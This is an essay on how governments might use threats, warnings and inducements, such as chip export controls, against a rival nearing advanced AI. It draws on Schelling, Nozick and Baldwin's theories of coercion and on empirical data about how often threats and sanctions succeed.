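# Threats, warnings and inducements towards a rival developing advanced AI

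## The problem of a rival close to advanced AI

Governments have long used threats and offers to keep rivals from acquiring dangerous weapons. In the 2020s they began using them over artificial intelligence too. They are concerned about advanced AI, meaning AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual work, with large effects on national power. A government that fears a rival's progress towards advanced AI can threaten harm, warn of consequences, or offer something in return for restraint. Most writing on the subject takes the United States and China as the two rivals, but the reasoning holds for any pair, and either country has to decide what to do about a lead by the other.

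### Three possible responses

In the "rival AI deployment problem", a thought experiment from 2022, a state must decide how to respond to strong evidence of a more than 75% chance that a rival will be able to deploy advanced AI within two years. The state fears for its interests or values if that happens. Deployment here includes releasing a system publicly, starting a training run that will probably produce one, and acting on the advice of a system that never leaves the laboratory.

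The state can acquiesce, which means letting the rival go ahead, though it may complain. Great powers rarely accept a threat to their standing so calmly, but some have. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while the Soviets were building their first atomic bomb, and Britain gave up its leading position to the United States without a fight. Acquiescence avoids a war, but it leaves the rival to decide by itself how carefully to test its system and what to do with it.

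The state can instead seek an agreement before deployment. The agreement would need to forbid deployment until the developer can show that the system is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its makers intend. It would also need to cover the system's uses. Drug discovery is easy to agree on, but research in fundamental physics is much harder because it might yield a new energy source or a new weapon. Making anyone believe the promises is harder still. The state that is ahead would probably have to let foreigners count its chips, learn what its largest training runs are for and perhaps interview its researchers.

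The remaining option is to threaten coercive action, starting with sanctions and escalating to clandestine operations such as theft or cyber sabotage, and then to military force. Iran faced all of these over its nuclear programme across two decades, including the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed some of its centrifuges. Such measures tend to delay a determined state without stopping it, and each failure adds to the pressure to escalate.

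An agreement is usually considered the least bad of the three options, but they overlap more than the list suggests. A state that is well ahead has little reason to accept limits unless refusing would leave it worse off, so it may take the prospect of coercion to get it to negotiate.

### Where the thought experiment has aged

To keep the choice clear, the scenario assumes that advanced AI arrives abruptly as a single system, that states control it, that they see a rival's deployment as a threat, and that they know how much progress the rival has made. As of late 2026, the assumptions about abrupt arrival and knowledge of a rival's progress look weakest.

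Several laboratories in both countries now release new models every few months, each somewhat better than the last. No single release is clearly the deployment that a rival must prevent, so a threat against deployment has no obvious trigger.

Good intelligence is just as doubtful. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count aircraft or missiles, and existing measurements are imprecise and often wrong. The policy researcher Miles Brundage adds, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), that outside signs alone are unlikely to reveal whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps says she thinks this uncertainty is the main danger of the years before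 advanced AI, because governments that cannot see what a rival has will misjudge it. Intelligence services will probably not have the confidence that the scenario's 75% represents.

States only partly control the development of advanced AI. Private companies build the leading models, and Brundage observes that their decisions now shift the competitive balance within weeks or months. A threat against a government therefore works only if that government can make its companies obey, which is probably easier for Beijing than for Washington.

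The assumption that states would worry has held up better. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes both the American and Chinese governments voicing concern about the technology, though that is not quite the same as fearing a rival's AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They trace much of the talk of a race to American sources, including technology companies that gain from it. They also think China might start racing if it came to believe the talk.

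### Why a lead is alarming

The plainest reason to worry about a rival close to advanced AI is economic. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics answer that new ideas still have to go through procurement and production, and that factories don't speed up just because designs arrive sooner. But a country that gained even a fraction of that acceleration before its rival could pull ahead in economic output and in everything that output funds.

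Advanced AI can strengthen a rival's military before it strengthens its economy. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company behind the Claude models, describes the Chinese military using models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek to coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles. It also reports that one of Anthropic's own models helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. The same ability can be used to find bugs to exploit, so a state whose rival acquires it first may be exposed for months. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and campaigns for tighter controls on them, so it is not a neutral source on the danger.

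A small lead is more worrying because AI can speed up AI research. A better model helps engineers write code and run experiments, so the next model arrives sooner or is better, and that model helps even more. If this loop makes the leader's research ten times faster, and its rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader will have used those six months to make progress that would once have taken five years. But if returns diminish, or experiments have to wait for scarce chips, the multiplier shrinks and a six-month lead stays roughly a six-month lead. Nobody knows which will happen, though AI agents already do much of the coding in AI development.

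Taken to its extreme, this reasoning leads to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. In the usual account, a state far enough ahead might locate and destroy an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. The opponent could then no longer retaliate with nuclear weapons and would have to do as it was told. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the best-known proposal based on this fear, under which states would sabotage each other's bids for superintelligence.

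The political scientist James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks it very unlikely that advanced AI would let a state disarm a nuclear-armed rival. The defender can cut its command systems off from outside networks, use decoys, move its weapons at random, or smuggle small devices into the attacker's cities in place of missiles. The attacker can never rehearse a disarming strike under real conditions, and would lose cities if the strike failed. A nuclear-armed state without advanced AI would therefore stay dangerous to invade. Fearon admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be the chief worry.

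Rendall and colleagues object that a threat which is hard to conceive of need not be improbable. That is fair, but it doesn't make a decisive advantage likely, and Fearon's list of countermeasures is concrete, while the opposing case is mostly conjecture. The dispute matters less to the study of threats than it might seem, because leaders act on what they believe about a technology, as Karl Mueller, another contributor to the Kreps and colleagues volume, notes. A government convinced that its rival is about to disarm it may attack first, even if the rival could never have done so.

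### Compute as the main lever

Most of what an AI developer needs is hard for a foreign government to withhold, because researchers can move, data can be copied, and ideas spread through papers and conversation. Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, is easier to withhold because it comes from physical chips that few companies can make. Each chip performs only so many operations per second, so anyone who knows how many chips a laboratory has also knows roughly the most computing it can do with them. According to Anthropic, most of the gains in AI capability over more than a decade came from using more compute.

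Several countries have leverage over the supply of computing power. American companies, Nvidia above all, design the leading chips, and American companies also dominate the cloud services that rent out computing power. Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, in factories that depend on Japanese tools and materials and on machines from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet equipment that prints the finest circuits. The United States therefore needs Dutch and Japanese cooperation to stop China from making its own advanced chips. China has leverage of its own through its hold on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and much industrial machinery, and has already used it in the dispute over chips.

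Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. Yet Chinese models have not fallen nearly that far behind. This is partly because Chinese companies still get access to restricted chips. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their flagship models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. Greater efficiency is another part of the explanation. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes laboratories getting more out of less compute, though American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training on the output of American models.

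Anthropic replies that efficiency is no substitute for chips, since finding a better algorithm takes many experiments, and experiments take compute. Both points can be true. The record so far suggests that restricting chips can slow a capable rival by months, perhaps more if gaps in the restrictions are closed, but it does not suggest that restrictions could keep such a rival from advanced AI altogether.

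### The competition in December 2026

The United States is ahead of China in AI, but its lead shrank through most of 2026. Chinese models trailed by 6% in June, against an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October the gap was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a state newspaper. The gap looks wider when measured in time. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best models with freely downloadable weights, most of them Chinese, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. A discussion of *How far behind are open models* puts the lag of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April, at five months or at eight to nine, depending on which American model counts as its equal. The trend may have reversed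 in November, when Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the two moves as an attack on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports delays to flagship releases, including GLM-5.5 from the Chinese laboratory Z.AI. Moonshot, another leading Chinese laboratory, expects its usual six months between major models to stretch to twelve or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s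 AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible lag of up to nine months. Both figures are forecasts from the first weeks of a new rule, and companies that want it lifted have reason to describe its effects as severe.

### Slowing a rival or making it safer

A government worried about a rival's AI may want the rival to develop advanced AI later, or more carefully. People often treat these aims as one, but they call for different demands.

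A government that wants to slow a rival can ask it to cap its training runs, buy fewer chips or postpone a project, or it can simply withhold the chips. The rival will take any such demand as a request to accept second place, and it will reasonably wonder when the pressure would stop, since the other side will always want a larger lead.

To make a rival's AI development safer, a government asks it to test models for dangerous abilities before release, publish the results and protect its systems from theft. Anthropic reports that only three of thirteen leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. Withholding chips cannot produce these measures, because the rival's own engineers have to do the work and somebody has to check it. But the rival has its own reasons to agree, since an AI system that escapes control endangers the country that built it as well as everyone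 else.

Anthropic argues that slowing China serves both aims. In a close race, it says, companies rush their releases and governments hesitate to regulate. An American lead of 12 to 24 months would leave time for caution and give the US more leverage in safety talks. Rendall and colleagues fear that trying to win will instead encourage secrecy and make joint safety research harder.

Formal models do not fully support either view. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses when a state that is behind will deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up, so keeping it behind also keeps it careful. This result does not extend to a capable laggard in a highly hostile relationship, which is closer to how many in Washington describe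 China. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the reward for being first is high, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too wide nor too narrow. A government that keeps widening its lead could therefore make such a deal impossible.

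Washington can withhold advanced chips from Beijing or offer them as a reward for safety measures, but it cannot easily use the same chips for both. Brundage proposes making access to the newest chips conditional on safety standards that outside auditors can verify, with exports ending if a country breaks the rules. This gives a rival something to gain by complying, which it would not have if Washington withheld the chips whatever the rival did about safety.

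## How threats, warnings and inducements differ

Brundage's proposal for conditional chip sales could be called an inducement or a threat. The label matters because rivals tend to react differently to threats and offers, and because the two burden the speaker at different times. Most of the terms used to distinguish them come from the economist Thomas Schelling, the philosopher Robert Nozick and the political scientist David Baldwin.

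### Would the speaker do it anyway?

A householder can tell a trespasser that he will call the police, or that he will shoot. Both are threats in ordinary speech, but in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) uses the word only for the second. Most householders would rather not shoot anyone, even a trespasser who refuses to leave, so the trespasser has reason to doubt the threat. The householder would want to call the police in any case, so when he says he will, he gives the trespasser true and useful information. Schelling suggests calling this a "warning". His earlier article *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) used "threat" for both, but noted that a threat to fight if attacked only reports the speaker's own incentives.

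Threats and warnings differ in whether the speaker would want to carry out the stated act once the rival has gone ahead. A threat commits the speaker to something it would then rather avoid, while a warning tells the rival what the speaker would then choose to do.

Suppose a rival must decide whether to start a training run that may produce advanced AI, and another state (the speaker) can respond with a trade embargo. In the table below, higher numbers are better. The last two columns describe two possible speakers, one that needs the trade and one that would be glad to stop supplying a rival that had become more dangerous.

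| Rival | Speaker | Rival's payoff | Payoff to a speaker that needs the trade | Payoff to a speaker that would want an embargo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Keeps trading | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Goes ahead | Keeps trading | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Goes ahead | Imposes embargo | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Holds back | Imposes embargo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the rival goes ahead, the speaker that needs the trade gets 1 by continuing to trade and 0 by imposing an embargo, so it will keep trading. A rival that knows this goes ahead and gets 3. To get its way, the speaker has to convince the rival that it would impose the embargo anyway. The rival then expects 1 from going ahead and 2 from holding back, so it holds back.

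The speaker that would want an embargo if the rival went ahead only has to tell the rival so. Both sides gain from this warning, because an uninformed rival would have gone ahead, faced an embargo and ended up with a payoff of 1. A successful threat leaves the rival worse off, with a payoff of 2 instead of 3.

If either speaker would impose the embargo even on a rival that had held back, the rival would get 1 from going ahead and 0 from holding back, so it would go ahead. Schelling makes the same point with a game in which a threat fails unless a promise goes with it. The promise to spare a target that complies is now called coercive assurance, and targets often doubt it.

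A speaker can make a threat believable by making it harder to back down, for example by staking its reputation in public or by handing the decision to someone who would gain from carrying out the threat. In the table, the penalty for backing down has to be larger than 1, because with a smaller penalty the speaker would still prefer to keep trading.

The embargo can deter the rival even if it hurts the speaker more. If it lowered the speaker's payoff from 0 to minus 10, a rival that believed the threat would still hold back. But the speaker's penalty for backing down would have to exceed 11, and a misunderstanding would do far more harm.

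Some commitments are credible without such devices. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling contrasts Churchill's vow to fight on the beaches, which nobody thought was calculated, with Britain's declaration of war over Poland, which was a policy choice. A threat to go to war over a data centre on another continent is closer to the Polish case.

Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" distinguishes threats from warnings by the speaker's reasons rather than its preferences. According to *Coercion* (2026), a university handout on the essay, he asks whether the speaker decided on the harmful act partly because it would make defiance less attractive. His example is an employer who says the business will close if the workers vote for a union. The employer is making a threat if it would rather stay open and commits to closing only to sway the vote. It is giving a warning if it would close anyway and says so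 purely to inform the workers. The disputed case is an employer who would close anyway but announces it in the hope of changing votes.

"Warning" seems the better word there, because the hope explains only the announcement, and the closure would happen without it. Schelling's test gives the same answer, but the two tests differ on an employer who is indifferent to closing and decides to do it in order to deter. Nozick calls that a threat, but it isn't one under Schelling's definition, which requires an act the speaker would rather avoid.

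It is also hard for a rival to tell a warning from a threat when the state issuing it controls the harm. A government might say that it will cut its networks off from any country that deploys an untested AI system. This is a warning if the government would want to do so for its own protection, even though it would be causing the harm itself. But the rival cannot see what the government would prefer to do, and a government making a threat it would rather not carry out has a strong incentive to present it as something it would be forced to do.

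Governments can also change their own payoffs. Schelling notes that when a speaker commits itself first and tells the target afterwards, the message is in effect a warning, because by then the speaker really prefers to act. It is more useful to still call this a threat if the speaker made the commitment to influence the rival, because otherwise every well-made threat would become a warning as soon as it was believable.

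### What the target expected

Baldwin's 1971 article *The Power of Positive Sanctions* defines promises and threats relative to a baseline, which is what the target expected when the speaker began trying to influence it. Carrying out a promise would leave the target better off than this baseline, and carrying out a threat would leave it worse off. A $100 bonus is therefore no reward to someone who expected $200, and a $100 pay cut is no punishment to someone who expected to lose $200.

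*Coercive Offers* sets out a test by the philosopher Steiner that ranks the target's position if it complies (*a*), if it refuses (*b*) and if nobody had proposed anything (*n*). The proposal is an offer if *a* > *b* = *n*, so that refusing leaves the target no worse off than if there had been no proposal. It is a threat if *n* > *a* > *b*, so that the target loses either way but loses less by complying. If *a* > *n* > *b*, it is a mixture of the two, which philosophers call a throffer. *Coercive Offers* rejects the test because an offer that nobody would want, with *b* above *a*, is still an offer. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect proposals attractive enough to change what a state does.

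The same proposal can be an offer or a threat, depending on what the rival expected to happen without it. For example, a government that banned chip sales to a rival last month might now say it will restore them if the rival publishes its safety tests. The rival would rather not publish, but would do so for the chips. If it expected the ban to last, refusing leaves it no worse off, and the proposal is an offer. If it expected the ban to lapse on its own within weeks, it has lost the prospect of chips without conditions, and the proposal amounts to a threat to prolong the ban. If it expected to get a few of the chips back anyway, the proposal may be a mixture of the two.

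A month is probably too short for expectations to settle. The rival's companies may still be planning around their old supply and treating the ban as a bargaining move. After five years without sales, the same proposal would look much more like an offer.

Baldwin describes this sequence as a stick that prepares the way for a carrot. Someone who wants a companion to row can start rocking the boat, which makes the offer to stop valuable. Schelling would call the whole manoeuvre a threat, and he concludes that threats and promises are best seen as aspects of a single tactic, since a promise to reward compliance implies a refusal to reward anything else. Baldwin answers that withholding a reward is a punishment only if the target was counting on it. A speaker can offer a reward for compliance and commit itself to do nothing if the target declines.

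Expectations are an awkward guide to whether a proposal is a threat or an offer when the expected course of events is unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Nozick's case of an owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. This is an offer if judged by what the slave expects, but most people would call it a threat because nobody should have been beating him in the first place. Nozick argues that when the expected and the morally required courses of events differ, the proposal should be judged against the one the recipient prefers.

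Between states, this rule would give the target a lot of room to argue about what it is entitled to. A rival can claim it is entitled to buy chips that everyone else may buy, and the exporter can reply that nobody is entitled to its most sensitive technology. The two states share no moral rules about trade that would settle the dispute.

David Zimmerman, another philosopher covered by the Encyclopedia, asks whether the speaker has blocked the target from something better. He considers it coercive for an employer on an island to offer a destitute worker a job at very low pay while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. On that view, if an exporter bans chip sales and presses other suppliers to join the ban, its later offer to sell to the rival is coercive. The Encyclopedia suggests that the coercion lies in blocking the boats rather than in the job offer. That seems right for chips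 too, because the ban does the harm and the offer would end it, though the rival will remember that the exporter imposed the ban.

A government that suddenly makes existing chip sales conditional on inspections resembles the drug dealer in an example of Nozick's. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses the example, in which the dealer will sell an addict the usual $20 dose only if the addict also performs a disagreeable task. Nozick considers this a threat because the addict expected the old terms. The handout on Nozick objects that a shop that raises the price of bread is making a poor and perhaps unfair offer, not a threat. A companion handout, *Coercion* (2026), credits the philosopher Harry Frankfurt with much the same objection.

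This disagreement arises partly because some people want the word "threat" to imply wrongdoing. Baldwin's definition is more useful to a government that wants to predict how a rival will react. Under that definition, the inspection demand is a threat if the rival expected the old terms to continue, whether or not the demand is justified.

A deadline does not usually turn an offer into a threat. If a government promises chips in return for safety measures agreed by 1 March, a rival that lets the date pass is no worse off than before the offer. That can change if the offer stays open long enough for the rival's companies to sign contracts and build data centres in the expectation of getting the chips. If the government then added a new condition in February, it would be threatening to withhold something they already count on.

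The deadline also has a credibility problem, because the government may still want the deal on 2 March, which gives the rival reason to wait. Schelling describes a house buyer with the same difficulty, who values a house at $20,000 but wants the seller to believe that $16,000 is his final offer. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A government could similarly write the deadline into law, although a legislature can change the law.

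### Controls with no demand attached

A government can also stop selling chips and say that it won't resume sales, whatever the rival does, so the rival has no demand to comply with. Under Nozick's definition of coercion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the speaker must announce a credible consequence for some act, and the target must refrain from the act partly to avoid that consequence. A ban without a demand meets neither condition. It is denial, which takes away the means of reaching a goal, whereas a threat of punishment leaves the means in place and tries to deter the target from using them. The Stuxnet attack on Iran was a more violent form of denial, and it also came with no demand.

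A minority of philosophers, including Grant Lamond and Scott Anderson, count direct force as coercion too. Their view has some basis in practice. Prisons use both walls and penalties for escape to keep prisoners inside, and a guard may not care which one works. Export controls can likewise both deprive a rival of computing power and hurt its electronics industry. But the rival needs to know whether it can end the controls by changing its behaviour. If it can't, its only sensible responses are to find other suppliers, build its own hardware or do without.

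Some cases fall in between. One of Nozick's examples is a listener who says he will turn off his hearing aid if the speaker says another word. Nozick doesn't regard this as coercion, because continuing to talk would be pointless but would not leave the speaker worse off. A government that says it will withhold the necessary chips if a rival begins a certain training run is in much the same position, provided the rival has no other use for the chips. Military writers, however, often call this "coercion by denial", meaning an attempt to make the target give up by convincing it that it cannot succeed.

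Denial works even on a rival that believes nothing its opponent says, and it requires no promise of restraint. But it doesn't give the rival a reason to stop wanting advanced AI, so the denial has to continue for as long as the rival keeps trying. Denial can also turn into coercion if the government later sets conditions for lifting the ban. The rival then has to consider what it would gain by meeting them and whether the ban would really end.

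### When the bill arrives

A threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. If it fails, the speaker must either carry it out at its own expense or back down and lose credibility. With a promise, the speaker owes nothing if the target ignores it and must deliver if the target complies. Baldwin builds much of his comparison on this asymmetry. If carrying out a threat and keeping a promise would each cost $10 billion, and the target is 90% likely to comply with either, the expected cost is $1 billion for the threat and $9 billion for the promise. At a 10% chance of compliance, it is $9 billion for the threat and $1 billion for the promise.

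Governments therefore have an incentive to exaggerate threats and keep promises small. Larger threats and larger promises both make compliance more likely. If the target complies, the government doesn't have to carry out its threat, but it does have to deliver what it promised. Baldwin's reasoning assumes that size doesn't affect credibility, which he admits is questionable in other contexts. The assumption is especially doubtful for threats against a nuclear-armed rival, which may ignore a threat too terrible to believe.

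Police forces can rely on threats because most people obey the law anyway, so punishing a few offenders costs less than rewarding everyone else. Hostile states are less likely to comply with each other's demands, so Baldwin suggests that promises should be more useful abroad than at home, contrary to the usual view. Governments may still favour threats because they overestimate the chance that threats will succeed, or out of pride, since rewarding an opponent looks weak. Baldwin adds that a state known for rewarding opponents may attract others who cause trouble in order to be rewarded.

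The two also require different preparations, since a government has to plan mainly for defiance after a threat and for compliance after a promise. Threats need more monitoring, because a target that can hide a violation has no reason to obey. A target that wants a reward has some reason to offer evidence that it complied, though the evidence may be false. A promise of chips in exchange for safety testing would still need inspectors, because a laboratory could publish good results and leave out the worst ones. Baldwin offers all of these contrasts as hypotheses, drawn partly from psychology, and does not test them on states.

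### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence uses a threat to keep a rival from doing something it has not yet done, while compellence uses a threat to make it stop, undo or start something. Threatening a government so that it does not begin a training run is deterrence, and threatening it so that it shuts down a run already under way is compellence. Schelling observes that compellence often means inflicting the punishment until the target acts, whereas deterrence means inflicting it only if the target acts. Baldwin would call an offer to end a punishment already under way a promise, since offering to pull a thorn out of someone's foot differs from threatening to stick one in.

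Most scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence. To deter a rival, a state can state its position and wait for the rival to move, but to compel one it has to set a deadline and often keep up a punishment that also hurts its own companies. The target of compellence has to change course in public, which is humiliating, and may worry that giving way will invite further demands. A government that has been deterred can say it never meant to act, and nobody can prove otherwise.

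This last point is also the best reason to doubt how large the difference is. Many states that appear to have been deterred may never have planned to do the forbidden thing. Baldwin draws on the political scientist Karl Deutsch's argument that the target of a deterrent threat is usually likely to comply anyway, because any act except the forbidden one counts as compliance, while other demands may be met only by one narrow act. If so, threats may look more effective at deterring because the demands are easier to meet. The sociologist Talcott Parsons had suggested that punishment is inherently better suited to deterrence, but Baldwin finds that Parsons offers no evidence and very little argument for this. A fair comparison would use demands of the same difficulty, for example asking one government to abandon a planned data centre and another to close an identical, just-finished one. Closing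 the finished one would probably still be harder, because the money is spent and people work there, but the gap might be much smaller than the historical record suggests.

Deterrence and compellence are also hard to tell apart for AI, because laboratories improve their models continuously. A demand that a rival go no further is deterrence if the rival has only planned its next model, but compellence if it is already training it, and outsiders may not know which is true. Schelling notes that the best defence against a threat is to carry out the act before anyone can make the threat, so a rival that expects such a demand has a reason to start training early and in secret.

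## Why threats succeed or fail

A rival that starts training early and in secret has decided that it is better off defying a threat than complying. Its decision depends on what the other state demands, how badly that state can hurt it, and whether it believes the harm will come if it refuses but not if it complies. Governments usually work hard to convince a rival that refusing will bring harm, but neglect to convince it that complying will prevent it.

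### The target's choice

Suppose that complying would cost the target *v*, the value of whatever it has to give up, and that the threatened harm would cost it *h*. The target puts the chance of suffering the harm at *p* if it refuses and at *q* if it complies. Refusing then costs *p* × *h* on average, and complying costs *v* + *q* × *h*. A target that simply compares the two will comply if

(*p* − *q*) × *h* > *v*

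Suppose a government threatens an embargo unless a rival abandons a project. The embargo would cost the rival $100 billion, and abandoning the project would cost it $30 billion. The rival thinks the embargo is 90% likely if it carries on and 10% likely if it stops. Stopping would save it $80 billion in expected harm, so it stops. Now suppose the government's own legislature begins debating an embargo for unrelated reasons, and the rival comes to think an embargo is 70% likely even if it stops. The threat is as severe and as credible as before, but the rival carries on because stopping would now save only $20 billion in expected harm and still cost $30 billion.

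A harsher threat can sometimes make up for this. An embargo costing $200 billion would raise the saving to $40 billion if it left both estimates unchanged. But if *q* is as high as *p*, no amount of threatened harm is enough. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) describes complying as a gamble in which targets risk some punishment afterwards to escape a worse one.

A threat may also fail because of one of the remaining terms. The target may think the speaker is bluffing (a low *p*) or believe it can bear the punishment (a low *h*). The demand may also be too large (a high *v*), as when one government insists that another's leaders give up power.

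Besides staking their reputations, governments can raise *p* by mobilising troops or holding exercises near a border. They focus less on lowering *q*. By Pauly's count, American National Security Strategies since 1987 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as promises to spare a target that complies.

A target also has to know what would count as compliance, or it cannot reduce its risk by complying. In 2003 a senior American official was asked what Iran should learn from the invasion of Iraq and answered, "Take a number." The official may have frightened Iran but didn't tell it what to do.

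### How often threats work

Pauly cites studies in which American threats succeeded 18%, 29% and 31% of the time, though the studies did not all count the same thing. The 18% figure comes from Barry Blechman and Stephen Kaplan's 1978 book on the American armed forces as a political instrument. The 29% comes from a 1994 study by Alexander George and William Simons, who counted two successes in seven crises and included cases in which offers accompanied the threats. Robert Art's 31%, from 2003, seems to include partial successes, since Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro report in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that the volume containing his figure found no complete success in 15 prominent cases.

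*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) is a broader collection that covers threats by all states. It contains 210 episodes in which one state explicitly demanded that another change something material, such as its control of a territory or its treatment of weapons inspectors, and threatened military force if it refused. In the table below, a threat counts as a success only if the target met the demands in full. It counts as a failure if the threatening state took what it wanted by force.

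| Threats in Sechser's data | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 87 of 210 | 41.4% |
| Threatening state spent more on its military than the target | 59 of 163 | 36.2% |
| Threatening state spent less | 28 of 47 | 59.6% |
| Only the threatening state had nuclear weapons | 6 of 33 | 18.2% |
| No such nuclear advantage | 81 of 177 | 45.8% |
| Threatening state also made a show of force | 81 of 162 | 50.0% |
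| No show of force | 6 of 48 | 12.5% |

Surprisingly, stronger states' threats are less likely to succeed. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that this is because a target that gives way acquires a reputation for doing so. The threatening state could compensate the target with a payment or by demanding less, but strong states tend to underestimate the harm to the target and so offer too little. The main example is Finland's refusal of Soviet demands in 1939, which led to a war Finland could not expect to win. Pauly doubts that payments would solve the problem, because the target would still suspect that it would be punished even if it complied.

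These are simple comparisons, however, and strength itself may not be why the threats fail. Strong states may demand more, or make threats over issues that matter more to their targets than to them. The data also include threats by states that may have intended to attack regardless of what the target did, as some scholars say of the United States and Iraq in 2003.

The nuclear figure is based on only 33 episodes, so it needs particular care. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined the question more thoroughly in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and concluded that compellent threats from nuclear states are no more likely to succeed than those from other states. They argue that such threats work best when the threatening state could seize what it wants or punish the target with little harm to itself, and that nuclear weapons help with neither. The question isn't settled, though,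 because other researchers have found that states with a nuclear advantage do tend to win crises.

The record of economic sanctions is similar. The third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and colleagues, 2007) rates 34% of 204 episodes as at least partly successful. Robert Pape re-examined 40 successes from an earlier edition and accepted only five. Both counts deal mainly with sanctions that governments imposed. Daniel Drezner's *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) also looks at threatened sanctions, and finds that many disputes ended at the threat stage and produced larger concessions than those in which sanctions were imposed. A later dataset by Clifton Morgan and colleagues therefore includes both threatened and imposed sanctions, with 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005.

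Pauly's own count of threats against nuclear programmes is much more encouraging, with 15 successes in 21 attempts (71%). But Pauly counts any concession as a success, including temporary ones such as closing a facility or admitting inspectors. North Korea's concessions between 1994 and 2003 are included, although it later built nuclear weapons. A government that wanted to stop a rival permanently would not count temporary concessions as successes.

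### Threats that leave no record

These figures mostly describe compellence, and they probably understate how well threats deter. Suppose 100 governments want to start a forbidden project and know that a powerful state would punish them for it. Eighty drop the idea before anyone threatens them. The other twenty go ahead and receive threats, and six give in. A historian would record a success rate of 30%, even though fear of punishment stopped 86 of the 100.

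Recorded cases are mostly those in which the target was already unusually determined, which creates a selection effect. Sechser excludes deterrent threats from the data and observes that some of the most important ones, such as the threat to answer an invasion with war, work without being stated. According to Pauly, the prospect of sanctions alone probably deterred Australia and Egypt from seeking nuclear weapons. Adding them raises the success rate only from 71% to 74%, but nobody knows how many other governments quietly dropped the idea.

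Low success rates are weak evidence against threats in general, but better evidence that threats often fail against a rival that has gone ahead despite knowing how the other side would react. The United States and China are both roughly in this position in AI.

### The assurance dilemma

Recruiting allies, passing sanctions laws and moving forces into position can make a threat more believable, but they can also make the target doubt that complying would keep it safe. Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma. In the embargo example, suppose the rival starts with *p* at 80% and *q* at 40%. Stopping saves it $40 billion in expected harm, more than the $30 billion cost of stopping, so it complies. If a campaign to show resolve then raises *p* to 95% and *q* to 70%, the saving falls to $25 billion and the rival no longer complies, even though the threat is more credible.

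Sometimes the target is right to suspect bad faith. Japan kept its diplomats talking to the United States in 1941 after it had decided on war. But even a government that intends to keep its word may be unable to, which Pauly attributes to three causes.

Threats can fail when a government makes several demands at once. If the same sanctions punish a country for its weapons programme and its human rights record, giving way on weapons may bring no relief. South Africa's leaders believed in the 1980s that nuclear concessions would not free them from sanctions over apartheid. Pauly proposes attaching a separate punishment to each demand, so that partial compliance brings partial relief. This also suggests that the threatening government is sincere, because it has to use political capital to decide which demands matter most.

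Having several coercers can also make a target doubt that complying will end the punishment. A coalition can make sanctions hurt more, but any member may go on punishing after the others are satisfied, and so may a legislature. In 2017, for instance, the US Congress restricted the president's power to lift certain sanctions on Russia. The threatening government can show the target that it controls the punishment by buying off possible spoilers or keeping them out of the talks until there is a deal.

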